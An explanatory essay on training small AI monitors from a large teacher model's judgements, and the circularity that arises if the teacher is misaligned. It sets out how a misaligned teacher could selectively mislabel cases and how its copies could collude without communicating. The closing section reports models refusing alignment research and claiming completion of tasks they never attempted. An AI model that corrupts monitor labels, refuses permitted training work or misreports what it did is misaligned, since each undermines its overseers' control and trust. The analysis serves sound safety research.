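# The circularity of training AI monitors on the judgements of a possibly misaligned model

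## How a large model's judgements are used to train a smaller monitor

An AI monitor is a model that reads what another model has done and flags whatever looks wrong. Its input may be a single prompt typed into a chatbot or a trajectory, which is the whole record of an AI agent's work, including the commands it ran, the files it edited and its closing report to the user. Developers have many of these records to check, so they want monitors that are small and cheap to run. A common way to get one is to have a large model judge a set of examples and then train a small model to reproduce the judgements. Researchers call the large model the teacher, the small one the student, and the training distillation. The verdict attached to a training example, such as "harmful" or "harmless", is its label. The teacher may be among the models that most need monitoring, and how much that matters depends on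 what passes from teacher to student.

A model is misaligned when it has aims or tendencies that its developers did not intend and would not accept. It is scheming when it hides such aims from its overseers to pursue them later. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues, 2026) requires both misalignment and concealment, so an agent that openly ignores an instruction is misaligned but not scheming. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) looked for cases outside the laboratory by searching more than 183,000 transcripts that people had posted on X. It counted 698 "scheming-related" incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, a category that includes misbehaviour with no concealment, and found no catastrophic cases. Clear-cut scheming is still so rare that researchers usually have to create examples to train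 a monitor on.

### Two error rates

A monitor typically outputs a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which a case is flagged. The true positive rate is the share of bad cases that the monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) ran Llama Guard 3 8B, an open safety classifier from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on 6,361 prompts with labels from other sources. The classifier flagged 4,241 of the 5,761 harmful prompts, a true positive rate of 73.6%, and 29 of the 600 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 4.8%.

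When bad cases are rare, a monitor is usable only if its false positive rate is low. Suppose a monitor reads a million trajectories, 100 of which contain sabotage, and catches 90% of the sabotage with a false positive rate of 1%. It will flag 90 real cases and about 10,000 innocent ones, so a human reviewer will find sabotage in fewer than one in a hundred flagged trajectories. Storf and colleagues therefore grade monitors by partial AUROC, which counts only performance at false positive rates up to 20%. They plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, measure the area under that part of the curve, and rescale it so that a perfect monitor gets 1.0 and random guessing gets 0.1.

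### Why the monitor has to be small

A large model can do the monitoring itself, without training, if given a good prompt. In 2026 OpenAI had GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its strongest models at the time, read 99.9% of the traffic from its internal coding agents. This can take a lot of computing power. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a reasoning model that applies the company's written safety policies took up to 16% of total computing power in some launches. The usual way to reduce this, described in the same post, is to have small, fast classifiers pick out content in sensitive areas and have the reasoning model review only that. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a Google DeepMind paper, surveys similar cascades and cites one that kept most of a language model's accuracy while using little more computing power than its first stage, which needed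 very little. The small model's accuracy matters more in a cascade, because whatever it passes as clean never reaches the large one.

Speed also matters, because a monitor that checks each request before the user gets an answer makes the user wait longer. The classifiers in *Paved with True Intents* (2026) take between about 5 and 25 milliseconds per prompt. In the experiments of da Cruz Filho and colleagues, a 66-million-parameter student takes about 24 milliseconds on an ordinary desktop processor with no graphics card, while guard models with billions of parameters take seconds on the same hardware. Their teacher, Llama Guard 3 8B, was needed only to label the roughly 97,000 training prompts, which took just under eight hours on a small graphics card.

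### How distillation works

A developer collects cases, runs the teacher on them, and stores its outputs. The student then makes its own predictions on the same cases, and a formula called the loss measures how far those predictions are from the teacher's outputs. Training repeatedly adjusts the student's parameters to reduce the loss.

The standard loss is cross-entropy. Write $q_k$ for the probability that the teacher gives to label $k$ on some case, and $p_k$ for the student's probability. Then

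$$L_{\text{teacher}} = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k .$$

If the teacher gives "harmful" a probability of 0.7 and the student gives it 0.4, the loss is about 0.79, using natural logarithms. The loss falls as the student's probability approaches 0.7, reaches its minimum of about 0.61 there, and rises again above 0.7. If the developer keeps only the teacher's verdict, "harmful", its target probability becomes 1 and the loss simplifies to $-\log p_{\text{harmful}}$. Training then pushes the student's probability towards 1, even though the teacher's was only 0.7.

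Nothing in this formula refers to whether the teacher is right. Correct answers come in only if the developer has some and adds a term for them. In the notation of Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, the mixed loss is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{truth}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{teacher}},$$

where $L_{\text{truth}}$ compares the student with the known correct answer and $\alpha$ sets how far the student follows the teacher. (They write the teacher term as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which differs from cross-entropy by an amount that the student cannot change.) At $\alpha = 1$ the teacher is the only authority.

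### Verdicts, probabilities and rationales

A teacher model can provide three kinds of training signal. The least detailed is a verdict alone. Each of Llama Guard's 97,000 labels, for example, was either "safe" or "unsafe" with a hazard category.

A probability carries more, and the classic demonstration comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, the paper that gave distillation its name. Their point was that a model's small probabilities for wrong answers are informative. An image classifier that is sure it sees a 2 will still rate a 3 as likelier than a 7 for some 2s and the reverse for others, which reveals what the classifier takes to resemble what. These probabilities can be tiny, so the method first flattens them. A network computes a raw score $z_k$ for each label, and

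$$q_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)} ,$$

where a higher "temperature" $T$ spreads the probability more evenly. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one, trained on correct labels alone, made 146. The small network made 74 once it also had to match the large one's flattened probabilities. In another run Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the data on which the student learned from the teacher. After they adjusted a single bias term, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had never seen one, and had picked up what it needed from the teacher's probabilities on other digits.

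The third thing is a rationale, a written explanation that leads to the verdict. The student learns to write the whole text, and the loss is the sum of $-\log$ of the probability it gave to each successive token (a word or piece of one). A rationale can transfer habits of judgement that a single number can't, such as which actions count as evidence and how much benefit of the doubt an odd command deserves. But the verdict is only one or two tokens at the end of a few hundred, so a plain average over tokens can give it too little weight. To prevent this, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, average the loss over the verdict and the explanation separately. They also repeat a caution from earlier work that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its decision.

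### The teacher as a ceiling

A student trained only on the teacher's judgements minimises its loss by matching them, including the errors. Suppose the teacher assigns a real act of sabotage only a 5% chance of being harmful. A student that correctly assigns 90% has a loss of about 2.2, compared with 0.2 for one that copies the teacher's 5%, so training moves the student towards the teacher's mistake.

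A student can avoid its teacher's random errors more easily than its consistent ones. If the teacher errs at random, most of its labels on similar cases will be right and the student can learn the majority pattern, but if the teacher gets a whole class of cases wrong, that pattern is itself wrong. *Prompt Candidates, then Distill* (2025) contains a related theorem about a teacher that learns from noisy data. The teacher gives the right answer if the correct label outnumbers every rival by a certain margin. A student that sees only the teacher's top answer needs the same margin, while one that sees the top two answers can succeed without it. This is another reason to train the student on more than the teacher's verdict.

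Da Cruz Filho and colleagues write of their student models that "the teacher is a ceiling," but their results only partly support this. Their half-billion-parameter student caught 70.8% of harmful prompts, against the teacher's 73.6%. The 66-million-parameter student caught 77.1%, more than the teacher, but its false positive rate was 10.3%, over twice the teacher's. The teacher therefore doesn't set a limit on any single error rate, because a student can always flag more prompts. The teacher's blind spots are more worrying. It often failed to flag personal information, and it marked some prompts "safe" in two collections that contained only harmful requests. The researchers could correct these labels because they knew how the datasets had been created, but they do not suggest that those were the only two collections with such errors.

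Every model the researchers tested did badly on "harmful advice", from the 8-billion-parameter teacher down to a network with 4 million parameters. They conclude that the category is poorly defined. That may be so, but the small networks all learned the category from the teacher's labels and could simply have copied its weakness. The test could at least expose the weakness, because the teacher had not labelled the test prompts. If it had, as the researchers point out, the scores would have measured agreement with the teacher.

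Adding ground truth to the training data raises the limit on how accurate the monitor can become. Ground truth here means labels known to be correct from how a case was built or from an outcome that someone can verify. Lu and Liu trained language models with 1.7 billion parameters under 24 teachers and found that even some teachers weaker than the student improved it, provided $\alpha$ was low enough. The strongest teacher raised the student's average score on downstream tests by 2.8%, less than the 4.3% gain from a teacher of the student's own size. However, these were general language models, and their ground truth was the next word of a text, which is free and unlimited, unlike verified examples of scheming.

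Islam and colleagues trained a classifier for harmful prompts, a task closer to monitoring. Their student learns from correct labels and from the teacher's probabilities and rationales. When the teacher's verdict contradicts the correct label, training drops both the verdict and the deliberation behind it. The student runs 19.4 times faster than its teacher and beats it in most settings, usually by about a point or less. This result depends on the filter, which needs a correct label for every example. Using a larger teacher does little to make up for missing labels. On some of the reasoning tasks in *Distillation Traps and Guards* (2026), teachers rated a wrong solution as more likely than a correct one more than half the time, and doubling the teacher's size improved this by only a few percentage points.

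### The deliberative monitors of 2026

One practical example is a set of monitors for detecting scheming, published in mid-2026. They are called "deliberative" because each one writes out a case for and against the agent before scoring it. The researchers gave them only the agent's actions, not its private reasoning, because such reasoning can be misleading or missing.

The process started with up to 8,688 trajectories from five kinds of source, with labels that came from the source datasets rather than from the teacher. Storf and colleagues created two of the sources, STRIDE and Gloom, and labelled them by construction, instructing a model to pursue a hidden goal for scheming examples and to behave honestly for benign ones. In STRIDE, however, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the whole of each transcript, and Claude Sonnet 4 sent back the unrealistic ones and then checked the rest against the intended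 scenario. Model judgement had therefore already shaped what the examples of scheming looked like. Storf and colleagues were concerned that a filter that looks for the same signs as the monitor will discard the cases that both fail to recognise. They gave the filter the details of the hidden goal so that it only had to confirm the scheming rather than discover it.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was then used again as the teacher. It received a long specification of what counts as scheming, with a severity scale, and wrote several candidate rationales for each trajectory. Each rationale had to list the suspicious observations, give the most plausible innocent and guilty explanations, and weigh the two before settling on a score. The teacher's judgement had the most influence at this step. If a candidate's score contradicted the dataset's label, the teacher tried again with guidance based on the correct label.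 The label could therefore override the teacher's judgement of whether a trajectory was scheming, but the teacher still supplied the reasons, including reasons for conclusions it had not reached unaided. It also influenced the degree of scheming recorded, since the labels were binary and the scores were graded.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the candidate explanations on their evidence, balance and consistency. Only the best explanation for each trajectory was kept, and if it fell below a quality threshold, the trajectory was dropped. A second model's judgements therefore determined which explanations the students were trained on.

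The students were open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Each received a short prompt and a trajectory, without the long specification, and learned to reproduce the surviving rationale and score token by token. Some then had a round of reinforcement learning that did not directly involve the teacher and rewarded them for how well their scores matched the datasets' labels, both in value and in ranking.

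On six datasets unlike the training data, the best of the main students, Qwen3.5-27B, had a higher average partial AUROC than all the smaller commercial models prompted to do the same job (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5). It scored lower than the large ones (Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6), which cost far more to run. It also beat its teacher, Gemini 2.5 Pro. One likely reason is that the student was trained on labels that did not depend on the teacher. Another is that the student was trained for this one task, while the teacher was working from a prompt.

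It is harder to tell how much of the gain came from distillation itself. When Storf and colleagues fine-tuned a much larger open model, Kimi K2.6, on 2,000 STRIDE and Gloom examples, it did no better than the same model with the best of 15 prompts, so a good prompt may give a strong model much of the improvement that a weak one gets from training. The deliberative monitors improved mostly by imitating the rationales, and reinforcement learning added a little. But the text they imitated contained both the dataset's verdict and the teacher's reasoning, so we can't tell from the size of the improvement how much each contributed.

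## The circularity argument, premise by premise

The deliberative monitors learned their verdicts from dataset labels and took only their reasons from the teacher. For many kinds of misbehaviour nobody has such labels, so a developer who wants a monitor has to rely on a large model's opinion of which cases are bad. That model may be the very one the monitor will watch, or a close relative of it. The worry that follows has five premises:

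1. On the cases that matter, the monitor's verdicts derive from the teacher's labels.
2. The teacher is the monitored model or a close relative of it, and it may be misaligned.
3. If it is misaligned, its labels may be wrong where its own conduct is at stake.
4. Those errors pass to the student.
5. No independent check reveals them.

The conclusion is that a lack of flags from the monitor is weak evidence that the teacher is aligned. The monitor would work poorly if the teacher were misaligned, and the developer doesn't know whether it is. The argument doesn't show that the teacher is misaligned, or even that the monitor works badly. A monitor trained on an aligned teacher's judgements may be excellent, though it would then have no misalignment in the teacher to catch.

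### What each premise requires

The first premise concerns only "the cases that matter", meaning the acts through which a misaligned model could do serious harm. A training set may have correct labels for every stolen password and deleted file but still depend on the teacher's judgement of whether an agent has quietly weakened a safety experiment. If a misaligned model would do its damage by weakening experiments, the premise holds even if the other labels are correct.

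In the second premise, two models are related if they share a base model (the network before its later rounds of training), belong to one family, or learned from text that one wrote for the other. Developers often use close relatives as monitors. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 covers Claude Opus 4.6, whose internal use the company monitored with a prompted Claude Opus 4.5. Before that, Claude Sonnet 3.7 monitored Opus 4 in its early deployment, and Sonnet 4 monitored Opus 4.5. By April 2026 Opus 4.6 was itself the monitor, according to Anthropic's risk update on the stronger Claude Mythos Preview. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that by August Opus 4.8 was monitoring part of the traffic. These monitors work from a prompt, with no distilled student model in between, so any errors the large model makes directly affect the verdict.

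The second premise requires only that misalignment be possible. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) calls a model untrusted if it is so capable that its developers can't rule out strategic misalignment. A model is trusted if its developers are confident it isn't hiding misalignment from audits, usually because it is too weak to succeed. A clean audit may not be enough to make a capable model trusted, because a misaligned one might recognise the audit and behave well during it. Prasanna and colleagues add that no model built for research does this reliably yet, so this part of the argument is still a projection.

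A misaligned teacher could produce wrong labels on purpose, or it could simply rate behaviour like its own as harmless. How widespread the errors are depends on the kind of misalignment. In its April update Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, where a single consistent misaligned agent drives most of a model's actions, from context-dependent misalignment, which appears only on particular and perhaps rare inputs. A coherently misaligned teacher might bias its labels wherever its interests were involved. A context-dependent one might label honestly almost all the time, and Anthropic reasons that models which misbehave only very rarely can help to supervise others, provided that their failures are independent. Independence is hard to achieve with closely related models, because whatever made one fail may also affect the other.

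The way distillation works gives some support to the fourth premise. A student model learns its teacher's consistent errors more easily than its random ones, and a misaligned teacher's errors about its own conduct would probably be consistent.

In the fifth premise, an independent check is evidence about a label's correctness that doesn't come from the teacher or from a model derived from it. Anthropic's staff carried out one such check in early 2026. They spent tens of hours reading transcripts that Claude models had scored, and chose a substantial minority of them at random, by string search, or by other methods that don't depend on a model's scores. They found few important misses and no sign of deliberate tampering. The monitoring pipeline in the April update also sends about 50 trajectories a week to human researchers, but it picks them from those the monitors have flagged, so this review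 can expose false alarms but not misses.

Anthropic also ran honeypots, which are staged situations that tempt a model to misbehave. In these, a Claude model acted as monitor and had a motive to overlook bad behaviour by another copy of itself. The tests found nothing concerning, but the grader was mostly Claude Opus 4.5, a relative of the model under test. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, also objected in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that models can probably tell that such scenarios are artificial. METR was "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. It still agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk of catastrophe from the model was very low but not negligible.

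### How much a silent monitor tells

Bayes' rule makes the conclusion precise. Let $P(M)$ be the probability, before any monitoring, that the teacher is misaligned. Let $d$ be the probability that the monitor raises an alarm if the teacher is misaligned, and $f$ the probability that it does so if the teacher is aligned. After silence, $S$, the probability of misalignment is

$$P(M \mid S) = \frac{P(M)\,(1-d)}{P(M)\,(1-d) + (1-P(M))\,(1-f)} .$$

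This example assumes a 10% chance that the teacher is misaligned and, for simplicity, no false alarms. Of 1,000 such teachers, 100 would be misaligned. A monitor with an 80% catch rate flags 80 of them and raises no alarm for the remaining 920 teachers, 20 of which are misaligned. A developer who sees an empty log can therefore lower the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 2%. A monitor with a 5% catch rate flags only five teachers and raises no alarm for 995, 95 of which are misaligned, so a developer who sees the same empty log should still put the probability at about 9.5%.

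False alarms make silence even less informative. If the monitor is as likely to flag an aligned teacher as a misaligned one, silence leaves the probability of misalignment at 10%. An alarm can be informative even when the catch rate is low. With a catch rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 1%, the monitor flags five of the 100 misaligned teachers and nine of the 900 aligned ones, so an alarm raises the probability from 10% to about 36%. A compromised monitor is therefore still worth running, as long as nobody treats its silence as reassurance.

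The formula uses the catch rate *if the teacher is misaligned*, which is hard to measure. Anthropic tested a version of its Opus 4.6 monitor that reads a model's reasoning and output without the prompt. It flagged all three deliberately misaligned models in the test, and 96% of a set of conversations, chosen for stealth, from SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model pursues a hidden side task. It also flagged 72% of synthetic reasoning, which researchers had produced by prompting another model to play a misaligned character, and 1.2% of ordinary internal traffic. These catch rates are far above 5%, but they come from cases that researchers had built to be bad. A scheming monitor could flag staged sabotage by other models and ignore the acts that it wanted to succeed. That would take considerable skill, and Anthropic thinks such collusion (models acting together against their overseers) unlikely.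 Still, an aligned monitor and a skilled schemer would both be expected to score highly on staged cases.

A developer can average the 80% and 5% catch rates, weighting each by its probability. Suppose that a misaligned teacher has an even chance of mislabelling the crucial cases and that, if it does, there is an even chance that the student absorbs the errors unnoticed. The monitor of a misaligned teacher is then compromised with probability one quarter. Its average catch rate is $0.75 \times 80\% + 0.25 \times 5\%$, or about 61%, and silence from the monitor lowers the probability of misalignment from 10% to about 4%. With evidence on whether teachers mislabel cases and whether students inherit the errors, the developer can revise these probabilities and recalculate how reassuring silence should be.

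Real safety assessments do rely on a lack of observed misbehaviour. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an explainer of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, says the report's most important claim is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight on purpose. Many of the later claims treat the lack of observed misbehaviour as evidence that there is none, which works only if hidden misbehaviour would have shown up.

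The same report also makes an argument from repetition, which applies to harms that people could reverse in time. A model set on harm would probably try more than once, many of its attempts would be monitored, and the monitor would probably catch at least one. This argument is strong if the chances of catching each attempt are independent. A monitor that catches each attempt only 5% of the time has a 92% chance of catching at least one of 50, since $1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92$. A blind spot, a class of cases that a monitor systematically fails to flag, removes that independence. If the student has learned that a type of act is harmless, it will miss the fiftieth instance as easily as the first.

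### Regress, ordinary error and self-review

In a circular argument, the evidence leads back to the model under suspicion. The question "who watches the watchers?", which people often use to raise the circularity worry, describes an infinite regress, in which every overseer needs another overseer. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* examines a plan that is something like a regress. People first confirm that a set of AI agents isn't scheming, then use those agents to build the safety case for each successive generation. The paper warns that the resulting assessments could be catastrophically misleading. Unlike a circular argument, though, the plan starts from human evidence, and each step could add more.

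Adding more overseers helps if their errors are independent. Three monitors that each miss 20% of cases would then together miss only 0.8%. But if the monitors share a blind spot learned from the same teacher, they all miss everything in it, and a fourth trained the same way would too. A regress of monitors can also become a circle if each generation learns from the judgements of the one before. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* compares this to the telephone game, because an instruction to check work carefully could drift over several generations into an instruction to make the work look checked.

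Ordinary teacher error is a different problem. Llama Guard often failed to mark personal information as sensitive, and its students could have learned to do the same if da Cruz Filho and colleagues hadn't corrected those labels before training. But the students were meant to screen people's prompts, not to monitor Llama Guard, so the arrangement wouldn't have been circular even without the correction. An ordinary error lowers the catch rate by the same amount whether or not the teacher is misaligned, and a developer can measure it on test cases and allow for it. In a circular arrangement, the monitor fails because of the teacher's misalignment, which is what it is supposed to detect.

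Self-review, where a model judges its own work, has problems that a distilled monitor may not share. Transformer reports that models tend to rate their own actions as safer and more correct than they are, and users of Claude Opus 4.5 have found glaring problems that it failed to flag but identified at once when asked. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, told Transformer that reinforcement learning discourages models from pointing out faults in their own work, because doing so lowers their reward. A distilled monitor is a separate network that isn't rewarded in training for the agent's success, and it may be unable to identify which model produced a transcript. But it can still have learned from its labels to treat certain acts as fine. Asking again in a fresh session may correct the leniency of self-review, but it is less likely to help when a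 monitor learned the wrong answer in training.

### Hard cases

**A teacher from another company.** The deliberative monitors' teacher was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The second premise therefore seems to fail when one of those monitors reads the work of a Claude agent, because the teacher and the agent come from different companies. The premise holds when the monitor reads the work of a Gemini agent, at least for the reasons the monitor learned. Circularity thus depends on both the monitor and the model it monitors, so a developer can't certify a monitor on its own as free of it. Models from different companies may still be related, because one company may have trained its model on the other's outputs. Even unrelated models may make the same mistake because they learned from similar text. That isn't circular, but the absence of a flag is just as uninformative about the cases both models get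 wrong.

It is harder to say whether the circularity argument applies when the teacher is an older model from the same family. According to a footnote in Anthropic's February report, Opus 4.6 learned early in its training from transcripts of earlier models, which had learned in a similar way from still earlier ones. A fault passed down this way could be present in both the teacher and the model it helps to monitor. But the teacher would not share a fault that first arose in the newer model, so it could judge that fault fairly, though perhaps less ably.

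The case that new models are safe also relies partly on similarity between generations. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic argues in the August report that its newest models probably resemble their predecessors, because it trained them in similar ways, and that it saw no severe, pervasive misalignment in those predecessors. The stronger this argument is, the less independent an older model is as a source of labels. METR questioned the resemblance for Opus 4.6 because it thought the changes since Opus 4.5 might be too large for the older model's behaviour to give strong assurance about the new one. A developer can't argue that a new model is safe because it resembles an older one and also that the older one's labels are independent because the two differ, at least when both arguments concern the same trait.

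**A teacher that supplies only rationales.** In *PinSieve* (2026), a system for judging the quality of online content, human reviewers decide each training case. A teacher model then writes a rationale that must fit their decision and refer only to visible evidence. Another model audits the rationales for faults such as "confabulation" and "forced rationalization", and the system repairs or drops the bad ones. The verdicts aren't circular, because humans make them, but the rationales can be, because the teacher writes them and they teach the student what to look at. If a teacher explains every correct verdict of sabotage by pointing to deleted logs, its student may miss sabotage that leaves the logs intact. An auditing model could notice this pattern, but it is an independent check only if it isn't related to the teacher.

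Known answers can at least show how often such a teacher is wrong. In *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?* (2026), the teacher, Claude Sonnet 4.5, predicted whether Chinese workers in flexible employment had enrolled in a pension, and gave its reasons. Its prediction contradicted the survey record in 1,483 of 13,322 cases (11.1%). For those cases, the researchers had new rationales generated to fit the true answer. The training text then matched the records in every case, but it still included 1,483 explanations of answers that the teacher hadn't reached by itself.

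The first premise fails, and the circularity argument fails with it, where correct labels exist for the cases that matter. Often they exist for only some of those cases. *OwlSight* (2026) trains a monitor for models' written reasoning. It takes the label from the model's final output if that output can settle whether a behaviour occurred, and otherwise from a judgement of the reasoning itself. If a relative of the monitored model made those judgements, the monitor could be circular only on the behaviours that outputs can't verify. With scheming, these are likely to be the more worrying behaviours, because an agent that conceals its aims well leaves little trace of them in its final output.

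### Circular evaluation

A developer can also introduce circularity when testing the monitor. If the test treats the teacher's labels as the correct answers, it measures how well the monitor copies the teacher. For this reason, da Cruz Filho and colleagues kept Llama Guard's labels out of their benchmark. The harmful test prompts came with labels from five public safety datasets, and the researchers set aside the harmless test prompts before training. When a prompt appeared in both the training data and the test, they deleted the training copy.

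We can use their counts to work out what a circular test would have shown. Llama Guard missed 1,520 of the harmful prompts and correctly passed 571 of the harmless ones. If its verdicts were the answer key, all 2,091 would count as harmless. An exact copy of Llama Guard would get a perfect score, so a developer relying on this test would choose it over a classifier that flagged every harmful prompt and nothing else. That classifier would appear to have a false positive rate of 73%, because 1,520 of its correct flags would count as false alarms.

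The benchmark is not fully independent of the teacher. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues chose Llama Guard 3 8B as the teacher partly because it scored highest on this benchmark among the candidates they tried, which may slightly inflate its results. They also mapped each dataset's categories onto their own seven without measuring whether people would agree with the mapping. An error in the mapping would affect the scores of both the teacher and the students.

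The researchers repaired the training labels using some evidence that was independent of the teacher and some that was related to it. Llama Guard had marked as safe roughly 240 prompts from the two all-harmful collections. Those labels were clearly wrong, but each prompt still needed a category. The researchers first used a smaller Llama Guard, a close relative of the teacher, to categorize about 140. They took the categories for another 11 from the source datasets and dropped the remaining 90, so the students were never trained on some of the prompts that the teacher had got wrong. The researchers also added the missing label to 1,711 prompts containing personal information.

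To test whether the corrections mattered, they trained one small student with them and one without. The differences were within the noise, and the student trained without corrections scored slightly higher on the main test set. This was a single run on whichever of their neural networks needed the least compute. Still, the result suggests that a benchmark independent of the teacher can fail to show that a known blind spot has been fixed if too few of the test cases fall within that blind spot.

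## Would a misaligned teacher mislabel on purpose?

The last calculation used an assumed 50% chance that a misaligned teacher would mislabel the cases that matter. Deliberate mislabelling would be more dangerous than unintended error, because the false labels would fall exactly where a future schemer needed them, but it would also be much harder to carry out.

### What deliberate mislabelling requires

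A teacher that labels one agent transcript at a time as "harmful" or "harmless" has to know or guess what its answer is for if it is to corrupt a monitor on purpose. The same prompt could come from a developer who is building a training set, checking live traffic, or testing the teacher on transcripts with known answers. A false "harmless" lets a single act through in live traffic, but in a training set it helps train a monitor that may read millions of later acts, and in a test it exposes the teacher. Developers have little reason to tell the teacher which use applies, though a capable model may pick up hints. In the pipeline behind the deliberative monitors, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes had to write a new rationale with guidance based on the correct label. That request would make no sense in live monitoring, where nobody has the correct label.

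The teacher also needs a motive that concerns events after the session, because its label changes nothing for the copy that writes it. The monitor may be deployed months later and watch a different model, so the teacher would have to care about its own later copies, a successor, or AI systems in general. Many kinds of misalignment involve no such concern. For example, a model that cheats on coding tests to get a better score is misaligned, but that habit gives it no reason to weaken a future monitor.

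A teacher that mislabels on purpose would also have to choose which cases to mislabel, because a developer would soon notice if it called everything harmless. It would have to label stolen passwords and deleted files correctly and save its false labels for the kinds of act that it or its successor would later try to get past the monitor. To do this, it would have to predict a strategy that it may not have formed yet, for a model that may not exist yet. It would also have to avoid mislabelling test cases, but a transcript whose true label the developer knows can look just like one whose label nobody knows.

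Finally, the false labels have to be consistent. A training set may contain thousands of labels from thousands of separate sessions. Suppose the teacher's copies mark a fraction $m$ of one type of sabotage as harmless, and nothing in the transcripts distinguishes the falsely labelled ones. A student that learns from the bare verdicts minimises its loss by giving every case of that type a "harmful" probability of $1-m$. If the monitor flags anything that scores above a threshold $t$, it misses the type only when

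$$m > 1 - t .$$

With a threshold of 0.5, more than half the labels for that type must be false, and with a threshold of 0.2, more than 80%. Below that level the false labels achieve very little, while each one still risks exposure. (A very strict monitor is easier to corrupt. If it flags only scores above 0.9, just over 10% of false labels will do.)

The four conditions will tend to hold or fail together, because a model that can infer what its labels are for is probably also good at spotting tests and predicting what its copies will do. It would therefore be a mistake to guess a probability for each condition and multiply them. All four become easier to meet as models get more capable, and developers usually want a capable model as the teacher.

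### How copies could agree without communicating

Copies of a model might be able to coordinate their mislabelling even though separate sessions share no memory, because the copies have identical parameters. Given the same prompt, they compute the same probabilities for the next token, and their answers differ only through random sampling. A copy can therefore predict what the others will do by working out what it would do itself. Thousands of human conspirators who could never speak to each other don't have this advantage and would probably fail.

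To collude without communicating, copies of a misaligned teacher would have to settle on the same rule for which cases to mislabel. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that even strangers can coordinate if one option stands out, which he called a focal point. When he asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York with no prior arrangement, many chose Grand Central Station at noon. For the copies, an obvious rule might be to approve any act that weakens human oversight of AI. Each copy could arrive at that rule independently. A rule such as approving sabotage only in files with an odd number of lines would be much harder for a developer to discover, but the copies would have no reason to pick it over a thousand others like it. They are therefore more likely to settle on a simple rule, which developers can guess and test for.

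Each copy would also need to think its own false label worthwhile. If 10,000 labels bear on some type of sabotage, one false label moves the student's score by about one ten-thousandth. A copy gains almost nothing by lying if it counts only the effect of its own label, but it can count the effect of all 10,000 if it reasons that the other copies will decide whatever it decides. Decision theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma against one's twin, and they disagree about which way of reasoning is right. A teacher would have to reason in the second way in nearly every session, even though a small difference early in a long chain of reasoning can lead to a different conclusion.

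Copies of a model can mislabel consistently much more easily by habit than by planning. If training has left the model inclined to judge some type of act leniently, every copy has that inclination, so the copies don't need to coordinate. Whether they then mislabel "on purpose" depends partly on how the phrase is defined. Most of the evidence so far looks more like habit than planning.

### Looking for sabotage of safety research

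The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has looked for deliberate sabotage in tasks close to labelling. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and was asked to improve, change or monitor the behaviour of an AI model.

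The researchers varied four features of the scenarios: the goal of the research, the activity, whether the model under study was the assistant itself or a different one, and whether the assistant worked alone or with a user. Some goals were ordinary, such as making a model better at mathematics, and others were likely to provoke resistance, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself or to report wrongdoing. The activities included writing synthetic data for reinforcement learning and choosing which monitors should flag a company's traffic. Sabotaging either could do much the same damage as false labels.

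Sonnet 4.5 simulated the user and the results of the assistant's commands. It could rewind the conversation and try another approach if the assistant refused or seemed to suspect a test. A language model graded the transcripts and flagged a small share as sabotage. Human reviewers read some of the flagged transcripts and judged all the ones they read to be false alarms. In most, the assistant had done something less than ideal but given a reasonable justification. UK AISI later tested Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 and again found no spontaneous attempts at sabotage.

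Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help with the research. They objected that self-preservation is sometimes legitimate, that an AI should not take part in its own training, or that the change was too sweeping to make without human approval. The overall refusal rate was no different when the model being asked was the one to be changed, although a model trying to protect itself might be expected to refuse more often in that case. The goal of the research affected refusals much more.

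A refusal does less harm to a training set than a false label, because the developer can see the refusal. But if the teacher declines to judge a certain type of transcript and the pipeline drops those cases, the student never learns about that type. Some refusals were also less visible. When working alone, Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often called the task-completion tool without having attempted the task. A labelling pipeline that only counted finished jobs could miss these refusals. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 refused substantially less often.

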